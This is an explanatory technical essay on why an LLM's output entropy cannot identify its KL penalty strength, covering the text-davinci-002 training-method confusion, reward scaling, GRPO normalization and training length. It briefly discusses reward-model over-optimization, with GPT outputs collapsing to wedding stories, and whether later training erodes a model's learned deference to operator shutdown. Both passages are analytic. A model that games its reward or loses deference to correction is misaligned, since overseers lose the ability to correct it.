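# Why a Released Model's Output Entropy Does Not Reveal Its KL Penalty Strength

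## Output entropy, the KL penalty, and a mistaken inference about an OpenAI model

Given a prompt, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the model also defines a probability distribution over complete answers to each prompt.

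Output entropy measures how spread out that distribution is, so lower entropy means more predictable output. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in nats is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is zero when a single answer has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when n answers are equally likely.

Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of existing text (pretraining). They then train this base model to follow instructions (post-training), and its answers usually become less varied. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions the complaint that ChatGPT seemed unable to produce more than a handful of jokes. The page *mode collapse* on gwern.net adds other symptoms, such as poems that drift into rhyme and "random" numbers that are far from random. "Mode collapse" is the older name for this loss of variety. Here,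 "diversity collapse" means any large loss of variety after post-training, however it is measured.

Some readers draw a further conclusion from the drop in entropy. Many developers train with a KL penalty, a term that holds the model close to its starting point, and these readers take a large drop as a sign that the penalty was weak. A small example shows what they have to go on. Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, with these probabilities before and after post-training:

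| Answer | Reference model | Trained model | Trained ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.784 | 1.96 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.108 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.36 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.28 | 0.74 | |

The reference model is the model from which training starts. Its entropy of 1.28 nats is close to the maximum for four answers, 1.39. The trained model's entropy is 0.74 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about 2.1 answers, down from 3.6. Answer A's share has nearly doubled, and the other three have shrunk in equal proportion. A weak KL penalty could have produced this change, but so could several training methods that have no KL penalty.

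### Post-training and the penalized objective

OpenAI set the early pattern for post-training with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the three steps. First, human labelers wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers then compared model outputs, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

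Later recipes have more parts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) sorts current methods into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer and usually gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The order and weight of these stages keep changing. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), open recipes replaced the single InstructGPT pipeline in 2024. They began with SFT, followed by direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central in 2025, and in 2026 recipes began to split into many specialist models. A released model therefore carries the combined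 effect of several stages, some of which may have no KL penalty.

Where there is one, it works as follows. The KL divergence of the trained model π from the reference model π_ref is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs over all answers y. It is the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities, with the trained model's own outputs as the weights. In the example the log-ratio is ln 1.96 = 0.673 for answer A and ln 0.36 = −1.022 for each of the others, so the divergence is 0.784 × 0.673 − 0.216 × 1.022 = 0.31 nats. It would be zero if training had changed nothing. Penalized training then looks for the model that maximizes

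expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The coefficient β is the KL penalty strength. Suppose A is the correct answer and gets a reward of 1, while the other answers get 0. Moving from the reference distribution to the trained one raises the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.784, a gain of 0.384. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.03, far less than the gain, so the trained model scores better than the reference model. With β = 2, the penalty is 0.61, more than the gain, so the reference model scores better.

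That arithmetic supports inferring a weak penalty from low entropy only if the reward, the prompts, the starting model and the amount of training all stay fixed. In that case, a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference, which in this example means a narrower distribution. (In the exact formula for the best distribution at a given β, β and the reward appear only as a ratio.) An outsider looking at a released model can't be sure that any of these other factors stayed fixed.

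The inference requires β to be identifiable from output entropy, meaning that no two values of β could produce the same entropy. Even leaving training methods aside, β is not identifiable this way, because entropy does not depend on which answers hold the probability. Reversing the trained column in the table, so that D has 0.784 and A has 0.036, leaves the entropy at 0.74 nats. But it raises the KL divergence from the reference to 1.36 nats, up from 0.31, because most of the probability is now on what used to be the least likely answer. So entropy does not determine even the KL divergence that the penalty acts on, let alone the penalty's coefficient, β.

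### Tokens, answers and meanings

People who report that a model's entropy has fallen may have measured different things. Next-token entropy, at one position or averaged over many, is the easiest to measure. Entropy over whole answers is the sum of the token entropies at each position, each averaged over the possible preceding text. If the four answers in the example are each ten tokens long and differ only in the last token, nine positions have zero entropy and the average per token is 0.128 nats, though the entropy over answers is still 1.28 nats. Long answers can also have high total entropy even when the entropy at each token is low.

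Neither number measures diversity of meaning. If A and B are two wordings of the same answer, there are only three distinct answers, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before training and 0.892, 0.072 and 0.036 after. The entropy over meanings then falls from 0.80 to 0.41 nats. A model could also keep many wordings but lose almost all variety in meaning, and its token entropy would then hardly change. Estimating any of these three entropies from outside is a separate problem. In the running example, "output entropy" means entropy over the four answers.

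### Why outsiders want to know β

β matters because the penalty limits optimization against the reward model, which Lambert notes can go too far because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, relays an example from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. A team there accidentally over-optimized a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. Usually the story led there plausibly, but in at least one case it stopped, and an unrelated story about a wedding began after a section break. The post also reproduces samples from an over-optimized OpenAI summarization model, whose summaries of different posts followed the same template, including its spelling mistakes.

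The KL penalty also affects behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. Suppose an early stage of post-training taught a model to defer to human correction, for instance by stopping when an operator tells it to, and a later stage rewards only finished tasks. The later reward does nothing to preserve the deference, but the KL penalty preserves it to some degree, because it penalizes every departure from the reference model's behaviour, whether or not the departure affects the reward. Someone judging whether a heavily trained model still defers would therefore want to know how strong the penalty was. Even a large β would be only partial reassurance, though, because the penalty applies to the outputs the model produces on the training prompts. If none of those prompts calls for deference, the penalty doesn't directly constrain what the model would do in a situation that does.

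Developers often do not publish β. OpenAI's public description of text-davinci-003 gives the training algorithm (PPO) and the source of the reward, but not the KL coefficient. Even when β is known, it may not be the only thing that limited how far the model drifted during training. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI explains that it mixed some of GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement-learning stage to preserve performance on academic tasks, and says in a footnote that this was more effective than simply increasing the KL coefficient.

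When a model's training records aren't public, people try to infer how it was trained from its output. The best-documented mistake of this kind concerns text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered to customers in 2022.

### The case of text-davinci-002

In that same announcement, in January 2022, OpenAI said that InstructGPT models were now the default on its programming interface (API) and that RLHF was the core technique behind them. But a footnote said that the versions on the API were updated models that used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI promised to describe later. Many readers missed the footnote or its significance, and assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model.

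Conjecture published its post on 8 November 2022. Its author, who writes as janus, first titled it "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". The post compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, and collected cases in which the newer model's output varied remarkably little. Asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer, and often gave individual tokens probabilities above 99%. These samples were drawn at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

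The random-number test has become the best known. When the prompt called for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 leaned heavily towards 97. Across other prompts of this sort, text-davinci-002's top choice typically had between about 10% and 70% of the probability and was most often 97, 33 or 42. Its ranking of the numbers also seemed unrelated to davinci's, so the change was more than a sharpening of existing preferences. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon broke down into nonsense. The narrowness did depend on the format of the prompt, however. When the prompt imitated a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002's distribution was fairly flat, even flatter than davinci's.

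*Mysteries of mode collapse* explains why this looked like RLHF. Pretraining rewards calibration, so a pretrained model's entropy should be as high as the data allow, without unfounded confidence in one outcome. Reinforcement learning has a reputation for destroying entropy. The author also found that when a reply was edited midway, the continuation tended to return to the same ending, which suggested training on the outcome of whole answers. Low entropy and these "attractors" fitted RLHF well, and nobody objected to the inference during months of conversations with dozens of people.

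By 19 November the author had heard from several credible sources that text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model, and added a correction to the top of the post. The author wrote that the observations were still valid, but that readers should substitute "mystery method" wherever the post attributed them to RLHF. Since over-optimized RLHF models do collapse in similar ways, the author concluded that some other method can have the same effect.

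OpenAI briefly described that method in its "Model index for researchers", whose entries are reproduced in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023). According to the index, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The index lists the method for text-davinci-003 as reinforcement learning with PPO, using reward models trained on human comparisons. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) expands FeedME as "Feedback Made Easy" and gives the base of text-davinci-002 as code-davinci-002, a later model than davinci with a great deal of computer code in its training data. Scale AI, which supplied human feedback to OpenAI, makes the same distinction between the two methods in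 *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no KL term. According to OpenAI's description, then, text-davinci-002 was trained without a KL penalty, so its low entropy cannot be evidence of a small β.

When a reader asked where the samples rated 7 out of 7 came from, Jan Leike of OpenAI said they were from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained the earlier models. If some were RLHF models with narrow output, fine-tuning on their best samples would have copied the narrowness, and a KL penalty in their training could still have contributed to it. Even so, experienced observers with free access to the model could not tell from its output which method OpenAI had used to train it.

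Readers have since argued over who was to blame for the confusion. The forum thread *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* accuses the company of misleading readers for ten months, from the January announcement to the model index, which it dates to October 2022. A reply in the thread says OpenAI never explicitly equated text-davinci-002 with the paper's InstructGPT, though it did little to clear up the matter. The footnote supports the reply's claim that OpenAI never explicitly equated the two. It was still a poor guide, because what it called "slightly different" turned out to lack reinforcement learning.

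### The comparison with text-davinci-003

OpenAI's release of text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, after the correction, made a direct comparison possible. In March 2023 another Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, attempted one with code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. It defined mode collapse as a large rise in confidence together with a fall in entropy. On the original random-number prompt, the RLHF model did not collapse to 97. On a reworded prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy. Across four prompts, the base model did not clearly tend to have higher entropy. The post also ran davinci on a story prompt for which text-davinci-002 had kept making the narrator walk out, and somebody left in six of davinci's ten completions too.

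The author concluded from this that RLHF has no special tendency to cause collapse, and suggested this is because RLHF includes a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model's entropy near the base model's, while fine-tuning on new samples has no such penalty. A footnote sketches why a small KL divergence implies a small difference in entropy.

The evidence is thin, and the author admitted this about some of it. All the entropy measurements concern random numbers. Two of the four prompts imitated a Python session and a command line, and a Python session was the only format in which the earlier post had found text-davinci-002's output fairly varied. The API returned probabilities only for the top tokens, so the plots have wide uncertainty bars. On the reworded prompt, text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer with a number between 0 and 100. The story completions came from davinci at temperature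 0.3, which narrows any model's output. The author also acknowledged that the GPT-4 technical report, which OpenAI released after the post, shows that RLHF made a model less well calibrated and lowered the entropy of its probabilities.

The argument from the penalty is also weak for this pair of models. In the InstructGPT recipe, PPO starts from the supervised model. A penalty that ties the model to that starting point would preserve any narrowing from the supervised stage, not restore the base model's variety. The bound on entropy is also loose, as the author suspected. At the running example's KL divergence of 0.31 nats, standard inequalities allow the entropy to differ by up to 1.10 nats with four possible answers, about twice the actual drop of 0.54. With 50,000 possible tokens and the same divergence, they allow nearly 5 nats.

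Readers raised other objections. One pointed out that the first version of the post used the wrong base model, davinci, and the author replaced it with code-davinci-002. Another doubted that next-token entropy was the right measure. In the wedding-party case, this commenter argued, the events before the wedding might vary enough to make the entropy at each token ordinary, and a graph of token entropy would not show that every story ended in the same place. After hours of writing Japanese verse with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the same commenter had found text-davinci-003 far more monotonous, the reverse of the ranking that the number prompts suggested. The author replied that an attempt to compare the meaning of completions using embeddings (numerical representations of text) had failed because the method put similar completions far apart.

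The entropy of a whole answer also depends on its length. In a test on 60 articles, Scale AI found that text-davinci-003's summaries were about 65% longer than its predecessor's. If the two models had the same entropy per token, the newer one's entropy over whole answers would be about 65% higher. Which model had collapsed more therefore depends on whether one measures variety per token, over whole answers, or in the kinds of poem each model writes.

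An author replying in the thread also questioned how much the penalty matters in practice and cited a remark in a paper from Anthropic, another AI developer, that it may be wholly irrelevant. The commenter who had written the verse answered that mixing in original training data, as OpenAI does, has much the same effect as a penalty, but neither could settle the question from the models' output.

Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the comparison with better prompts. The company was already withdrawing access to code-davinci-002 during the discussion, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* set 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

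## Reward scale: only the ratio of reward to penalty shows

According to OpenAI, text-davinci-002 was trained without a KL penalty, so its low entropy cannot be used to infer the strength of one. Even when a developer does use a penalty and trains to the optimum of the penalized objective, an outsider cannot recover the penalty strength β from the output, because the final distribution depends on β only through the reward divided by β.

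### The optimum of penalized training

For each prompt, the distribution π* that maximizes the penalized objective has a closed form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) has a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

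expected reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique maximizer. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers and notes that it holds both for rewards learned from human preferences and for verifiable rewards.

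In the running example, answer A earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and β = 0.59. Then exp(1/0.59) is 5.44, so A's weight becomes 0.4 × 5.44 = 2.18, while B, C and D keep 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The weights add up to Z = 2.78, and dividing by Z gives 0.784, 0.108, 0.072 and 0.036, which are the trained model's probabilities in the first table. No other distribution scores higher on the objective at this β.

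*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs. The reference model is a prior belief about which answers are good, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the updated belief. Someone who can see both the prior and the updated belief can work out how strong the evidence was, but that strength depends only on the ratio r/β, so they can't determine the reward and β separately.

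### Rescaling and shifting the reward

Multiplying the reward and β by the same number doesn't change r/β, so the optimum stays the same. The table shows several combinations of reward and β for the running example. The tilt column gives the difference in r/β between A and the other answers, which is the tilt strength θ for a reward counted as 1 for A and 0 for the rest.

| Reward for A | Reward for B, C, D | β | Tilt (θ) | Probability of A | Entropy (nats) |
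|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.69 | 0.784 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.9 | 1.69 | 0.784 | 0.74 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.18 | 1.69 | 0.784 | 0.74 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.59 | 3.39 | 0.952 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.644 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 5.00 | 0.990 | 0.07 |

The first three rows describe the same model, although β varies tenfold. With β fixed at 0.59, the entropy is 0.74 nats if wrong answers score 0 and 0.24 nats if they score −1, but the choice between those scores is not evidence of how cautious the developer was. In the last two rows, the model with the larger β has far lower entropy, contrary to the usual inference, because its reward is ten times larger.

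Adding a constant to the reward has no effect on the optimum either. If every answer to a prompt gains b points, every exponential and Z are multiplied by exp(b/β), which cancels. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Two reward models, one with scores from 10 to 15 and the other with scores from −3 to 2, lead to the same optimum if the differences between answers to each prompt match.

Without some knowledge of the reward, even a full list of the reference and trained probabilities rules out no value of β. For any β and any trained distribution π that gives some probability to each answer, the reward β ln(π/π_ref) makes π the optimum. For the trained model in the example and β = 5.9, this reward is 3.97 for A and −6.03 for each of the other answers, which is the reward of 10 and 0 shifted down by 6.03. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian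 and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a reward of this kind to make the optimum a chosen mixture of old and new behaviour.

### Small reward gaps and equal rewards

The closed form also gives the odds between any two answers, because Z cancels:

ln[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues explain in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025; published at ICLR 2026) that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the optimal policy favours the better answer by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. They conclude that correctly optimizing the objective causes diversity to collapse, so a better optimizer would not prevent it.

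*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, claiming that KL and entropy regularization prevent mode collapse. It argues that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum. That is true, but an answer with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ will never show up in a sample. A model can therefore give every answer a nonzero probability and still tell the same few jokes, which is what people complain about.

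When two answers have the same reward, the last term in the equation vanishes, and the optimum keeps their reference odds for every β (which can also be used to test how a model was trained). These fixed odds limit how low the entropy can go. If A and B are the correct answers, their odds stay at 4 to 3 however weak the penalty, and the entropy can't fall below 0.68 nats. If A and D are the correct pair, their odds stay at 4 to 1 and the lower limit is 0.50 nats. If all four answers are correct, the entropy is 1.28 nats for every β.

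GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. They used the ordinary KL penalty with a range of β values, and all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already produced more often. The formula explains the lean towards 1, but it explains the near-total loss of 2 only if the starting model already output 1 almost every time. It does not predict that any run should settle on 2. Some of the collapse must therefore come from the training process rather than from the optimum of the training objective.

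Two theoretical papers support this. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model GRPO without a KL penalty and find that, among equally correct answers, the one that starts out most likely eventually ends up with all the probability. With a penalty, the optimal policy would still give the others some probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that weak regularization does not fully explain collapse, which it traces to the objective of maximizing expected reward.

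MARA, the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, shows that a small change in reward can noticeably change entropy. It gives less likely good answers a small bonus, chosen so that all good answers end up equally probable. If A and D are both correct and β = 0.001, the bonus for D is β ln 4, or about 0.0014 on top of a reward of 1. This raises the entropy from 0.50 to 0.69 nats with the same β. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to produce the two numbers almost equally often.

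### Where the reward's scale comes from

For a verifiable reward, the developer sets the scale by choosing how many points a correct answer earns. A reward model usually gets its scale from comparisons. The standard approach fits scores so that the predicted chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). The scores therefore reflect confidence as well as rank, since a gap of 1 means a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers y₁, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

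Suppose people prefer A to each of the other three answers 73% of the time. A calibrated reward model gives A a lead of 1, and training with β = 0.59 produces an output entropy of 0.74 nats. An overconfident reward model that predicts 88% ranks the answers identically but gives A a lead of 2, and the same β produces 0.24 nats. A larger lead can come from labelers who agree more, or simply from longer training. If every comparison in the data favours the same answer, the fit keeps improving as the lead grows, and the formula sets no limit on it.

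GX-Chen and colleagues' results on creative questions suggest that two reward models can score on very different scales. After GRPO training, the average score rose from 10.94 to 14.80 under the reward model used in training, and from 1.17 to 1.32 under a different reward model on test questions. The comparison is rough because these averages cover different prompts, and the tilt depends on the spread of scores among answers to one prompt. Still, the same β is unlikely to have the same effect with both reward models.

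A larger reward scale also magnifies the reward model's errors. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, applies the odds formula to a reward that only approximates true quality. If the reward model gives the worse of two equally likely images a higher score, the optimum makes that image more likely than the better one by a factor of exp(gap/β), and doubling the reward scale squares this factor.

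Errors in a verifiable reward can have the opposite effect. The objective depends only on each answer's average reward, so a checker that passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones reduces the reward gap between them from 1 to 0.8. At β = 0.59, this raises the optimum's entropy from 0.74 to 0.87 nats. A reader who estimated β from entropy alone would attribute the increase to a stronger penalty.

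Statisticians have long known of the same ambiguity in the logit model, which predicts what people will pick from a set of options. It gives option i the probability exp(μVᵢ) / Σ exp(μVⱼ), where V is the option's utility to the chooser and the scale μ shrinks as choices become more random. The data determine only the product μV. A shopper who nearly always buys the same brand may strongly prefer it, or may prefer it only slightly but choose with little randomness. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, Swait and Louviere (1993) warned that few marketing researchers recognized this ambiguity, and that the unit of utility is inversely related to the error variance. According to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, some researchers argue that much of the apparent variation in consumers' tastes is actually variation in scale.

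Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the optimum of standard RLHF is a weighted geometric average of the reference distribution and a logit choice distribution built from the rewards, with weight 1/β on the logit distribution. So 1/β multiplies the reward just as μ multiplies utility. Choice researchers can estimate the ratio of two groups' scales if they assume that both groups have the same tastes. Likewise, someone who knew that two fully trained models shared a reference model and a reward could estimate the ratio of their β values, but not either value alone.

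### Entropy can rise

So far, more tilt has meant less entropy, but that is because the rewarded answer A was already the most likely one. To see what happens in general, write the trained distribution as π_θ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(θ r(y))/Z and ask how its entropy H changes as θ grows. Taking logarithms gives

ln π_θ(y) = ln π_ref(y) + θ r(y) − ln Z.

The derivative of ln Z with respect to θ is the average reward under π_θ. An answer's log-probability therefore rises at a rate equal to its reward minus that average. Differentiating H = −Σ π_θ ln π_θ then gives dH/dθ = −Cov(r, ln π_θ), and substituting the line above for ln π_θ leads to

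dH/dθ = −θ Var(r) − Cov(r, ln π_ref),

with the variance and the covariance both taken under the tilted distribution π_θ.

The variance term can only lower entropy, and it is zero when θ is zero. The covariance is positive when answers that are likely under the reference model tend to get higher rewards. Entropy then falls from the start, as it does when A is the rewarded answer. If unlikely answers tend to get higher rewards, the covariance is negative and entropy rises at first.

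An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* helps explain why a KL penalty permits this. The negative of the KL divergence equals the trained model's entropy plus the average of ln π_ref over its outputs. The penalty therefore favours both variety and outputs that are likely under the reference model. When the reference model's distribution is uneven, rewarding a rare answer can make the trained model's distribution more even.

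If D, the rarest answer, is the only one that earns a reward of 1, the derivative of entropy with respect to θ is −d(1 − d)(θ − 1.14), where d is D's probability. Entropy therefore rises until θ reaches 1.14 and falls afterwards.

| Tilt (θ) | β for a reward of 1 | Probability of D | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no training | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 1.14 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 1.36 | 0.10 |
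| 1.96 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| 3.51 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 1.32 |

At θ = 1.96 the entropy has returned to its starting value, although D has gone from the least likely answer to the most likely. Entropy alone would therefore not show that training had changed the model. The KL divergence is 0.39 nats, larger than the 0.31 nats of the model trained to prefer A, even though that model's entropy fell by more than half a nat. A reward for correctness could well have this effect on a difficult question that the reference model usually gets wrong.

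Developers often publish their reward scale, but the last row shows that the reader also needs to know which answers earned the reward to infer β from entropy. With a reward of 1 for the right answer, an entropy of 0.74 nats corresponds to β = 0.59 if the right answer is A and to β = 0.28 if it is D.

### GRPO's division by the standard deviation

GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, at first appears to remove the problem of scale. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards. The update uses this result, called the advantage, instead of the raw reward. As Vojnovic and Yun note, shifting or rescaling all the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. Under GRPO, a reward of 10 therefore has the same effect as a reward of 1, and raising β from 0.59 to 5.9 no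 longer cancels out the change in reward.

But the division introduces a scale of its own for each prompt. If the reward is 1 or 0 and a fraction p of a large group is correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A correct answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)), and the gap between them is

1/√(p(1 − p)).

This is 2 when half the answers are correct and 10 when 99% are. The same β therefore permits a much stronger tilt on a prompt the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong than on one it gets right half the time.

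*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a "question-level difficulty bias" and introduces Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, Dr. GRPO increases the success rate p, while GRPO increases 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is exactly the gap above. Both objectives end with every prompt solved when there is no KL penalty, but they stop at different points when there is one.

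Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out where GRPO stops. The gap depends on the success rate, and the success rate depends on the gap, so Mroueh treats training as a sequence of rounds, each of which finds the penalized optimum for the advantages measured in the round before. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, a success rate p at which the process settles must satisfy

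ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[p_ref/(1 − p_ref)] = 1/(β√(p(1 − p))),

where p_ref is the reference model's success rate. Any such fixed point is higher than p_ref. In the running example p_ref is 0.4, and the process settles at 0.784 when β is 1.43. That is the same trained model as before, from the same reward of 1 or 0, but with a β more than twice as large as the 0.59 that ordinary penalized training required.

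The feedback can also make the entropy jump. As success becomes more common, the standard deviation shrinks, the gap widens and the tilt increases. In the example, lowering β from 1.43 to 1.28 raises A's settling point to 0.89 and lowers the entropy to 0.45 nats. Just below 1.28, that settling point disappears and A's probability climbs almost to 1, leaving almost no entropy. Mroueh's plots show similarly sharp transitions for other starting points. Near such a threshold, a very small difference in β could cause a large difference in entropy between two models.

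Mroueh's analysis leaves out clipping, a limit GRPO places on each update, and assumes each round reaches its optimum. In a test on school mathematics problems with a small Qwen model and β = 0.1, the average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates on individual problems moved closer to the predicted fixed points during training and then levelled off, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical error. The success rate converged to 1 on some problems, oscillated on others, and hardly changed on those the model never solved at the start.

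For each sampled answer, GRPO's penalty is π_ref/π − ln(π_ref/π) − 1, whose average equals KL(π ‖ π_ref) when the samples come from the current model. But Vojnovic and Yun show that the gradient that training follows is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Training therefore does not settle on an exponential tilt of the reference. For a binary reward and large groups, their condition for where it settles reduces to p − p_ref = √(p(1 − p))/β, and the example reaches p = 0.784 at β = 1.07.

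| Training objective (reward 1 for A, 0 otherwise) | β that gives A a probability of 0.784 |
|---|---|
| Raw reward with the exact KL penalty | 0.59 |
| GRPO advantages with the exact KL penalty | 1.43 |
| GRPO advantages with GRPO's own penalty | 1.07 |

All three rows produce the same four probabilities, because each objective leaves the odds among the three wrong answers unchanged.

Real groups are also much smaller than these formulas assume. If a group's answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that update. At a success rate of 99%, about 92% of groups of eight contain only correct answers. Averaging over all groups of eight, with zeros for the uniform ones, reduces the gap from 10 to about 2.6. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the multiplier 1/σ in training with groups of eight and found an average of 2.84 on the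 hardest prompts and 2.43 on easy ones, counting only groups with mixed results. The two kinds of prompt differed more in how often they contributed to an update, with 2.14 steps per run for the hardest and 5.26 for the easy ones.

An imperfect checker narrows the gap as well. Rad and colleagues show that the gap becomes J/σ, where J is the share of correct answers the checker passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards it gives. With the checker that passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the gap in a large group at a 99% success rate is again about 2.6. So even someone who knows that a developer used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 would still need the group size and the checker's error rates to work out β from A's probability.

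## Training length and optimizer settings

The distributions given so far for each β are the ones training eventually converges to. Developers often stop earlier, while the tilt is still growing, so a short run with no penalty can end with the same four probabilities as a long run with a fairly strong penalty.

### Trading steps for penalty

The trade is easiest to calculate for the natural policy gradient, a training rule that measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, not by how much the model's parameters change. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, use it as one of two simplified models of GRPO. For a finite set of answers, each step multiplies every answer's probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to add up to 1:

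π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η [r(y) − β ln(π_t(y)/π_ref(y))]).

Here t counts steps, η is the step size, and the bracket holds the answer's reward minus the penalty on its log-ratio.

Suppose that after t steps the model is the reference model tilted with strength θ_t. Its log-ratio for each answer is then θ_t r(y) minus a constant, and the rescaling removes the constant. The next step adds η(1 − βθ_t) r(y) to the exponent, so the model is still a tilt of the reference, with strength

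θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η(1 − βθ_t).

Training starts at θ = 0. Without a penalty, every step adds η, so θ = ηt. With a penalty, each step adds less than the one before, and

θ = (1/β)(1 − (1 − ηβ)^t).

As long as ηβ is below 1, this approaches 1/β, the tilt at the optimum. The running example, with a reward of 1 for A and a step size of 0.01, gives these figures:

| β | Steps to reach 0.74 nats | Entropy if training continues indefinitely (nats) |
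|---|---|---|
| 0 | 169 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 207 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 283 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 375 | 0.62 |
| 0.59 | only in the limit | 0.74 |

When the first four runs reach 0.74 nats, they have the same probability for every answer, not just the same entropy. If the developer stops training there, the model's answers to this prompt can't show whether β was 0 or 0.5. The usual inference, that lower entropy means a weaker penalty, can even rank two runs in the wrong order. A run with no penalty that stops after 100 steps has an entropy of 1.01 nats, while a run with β = 0.4 that continues to its optimum has 0.46.

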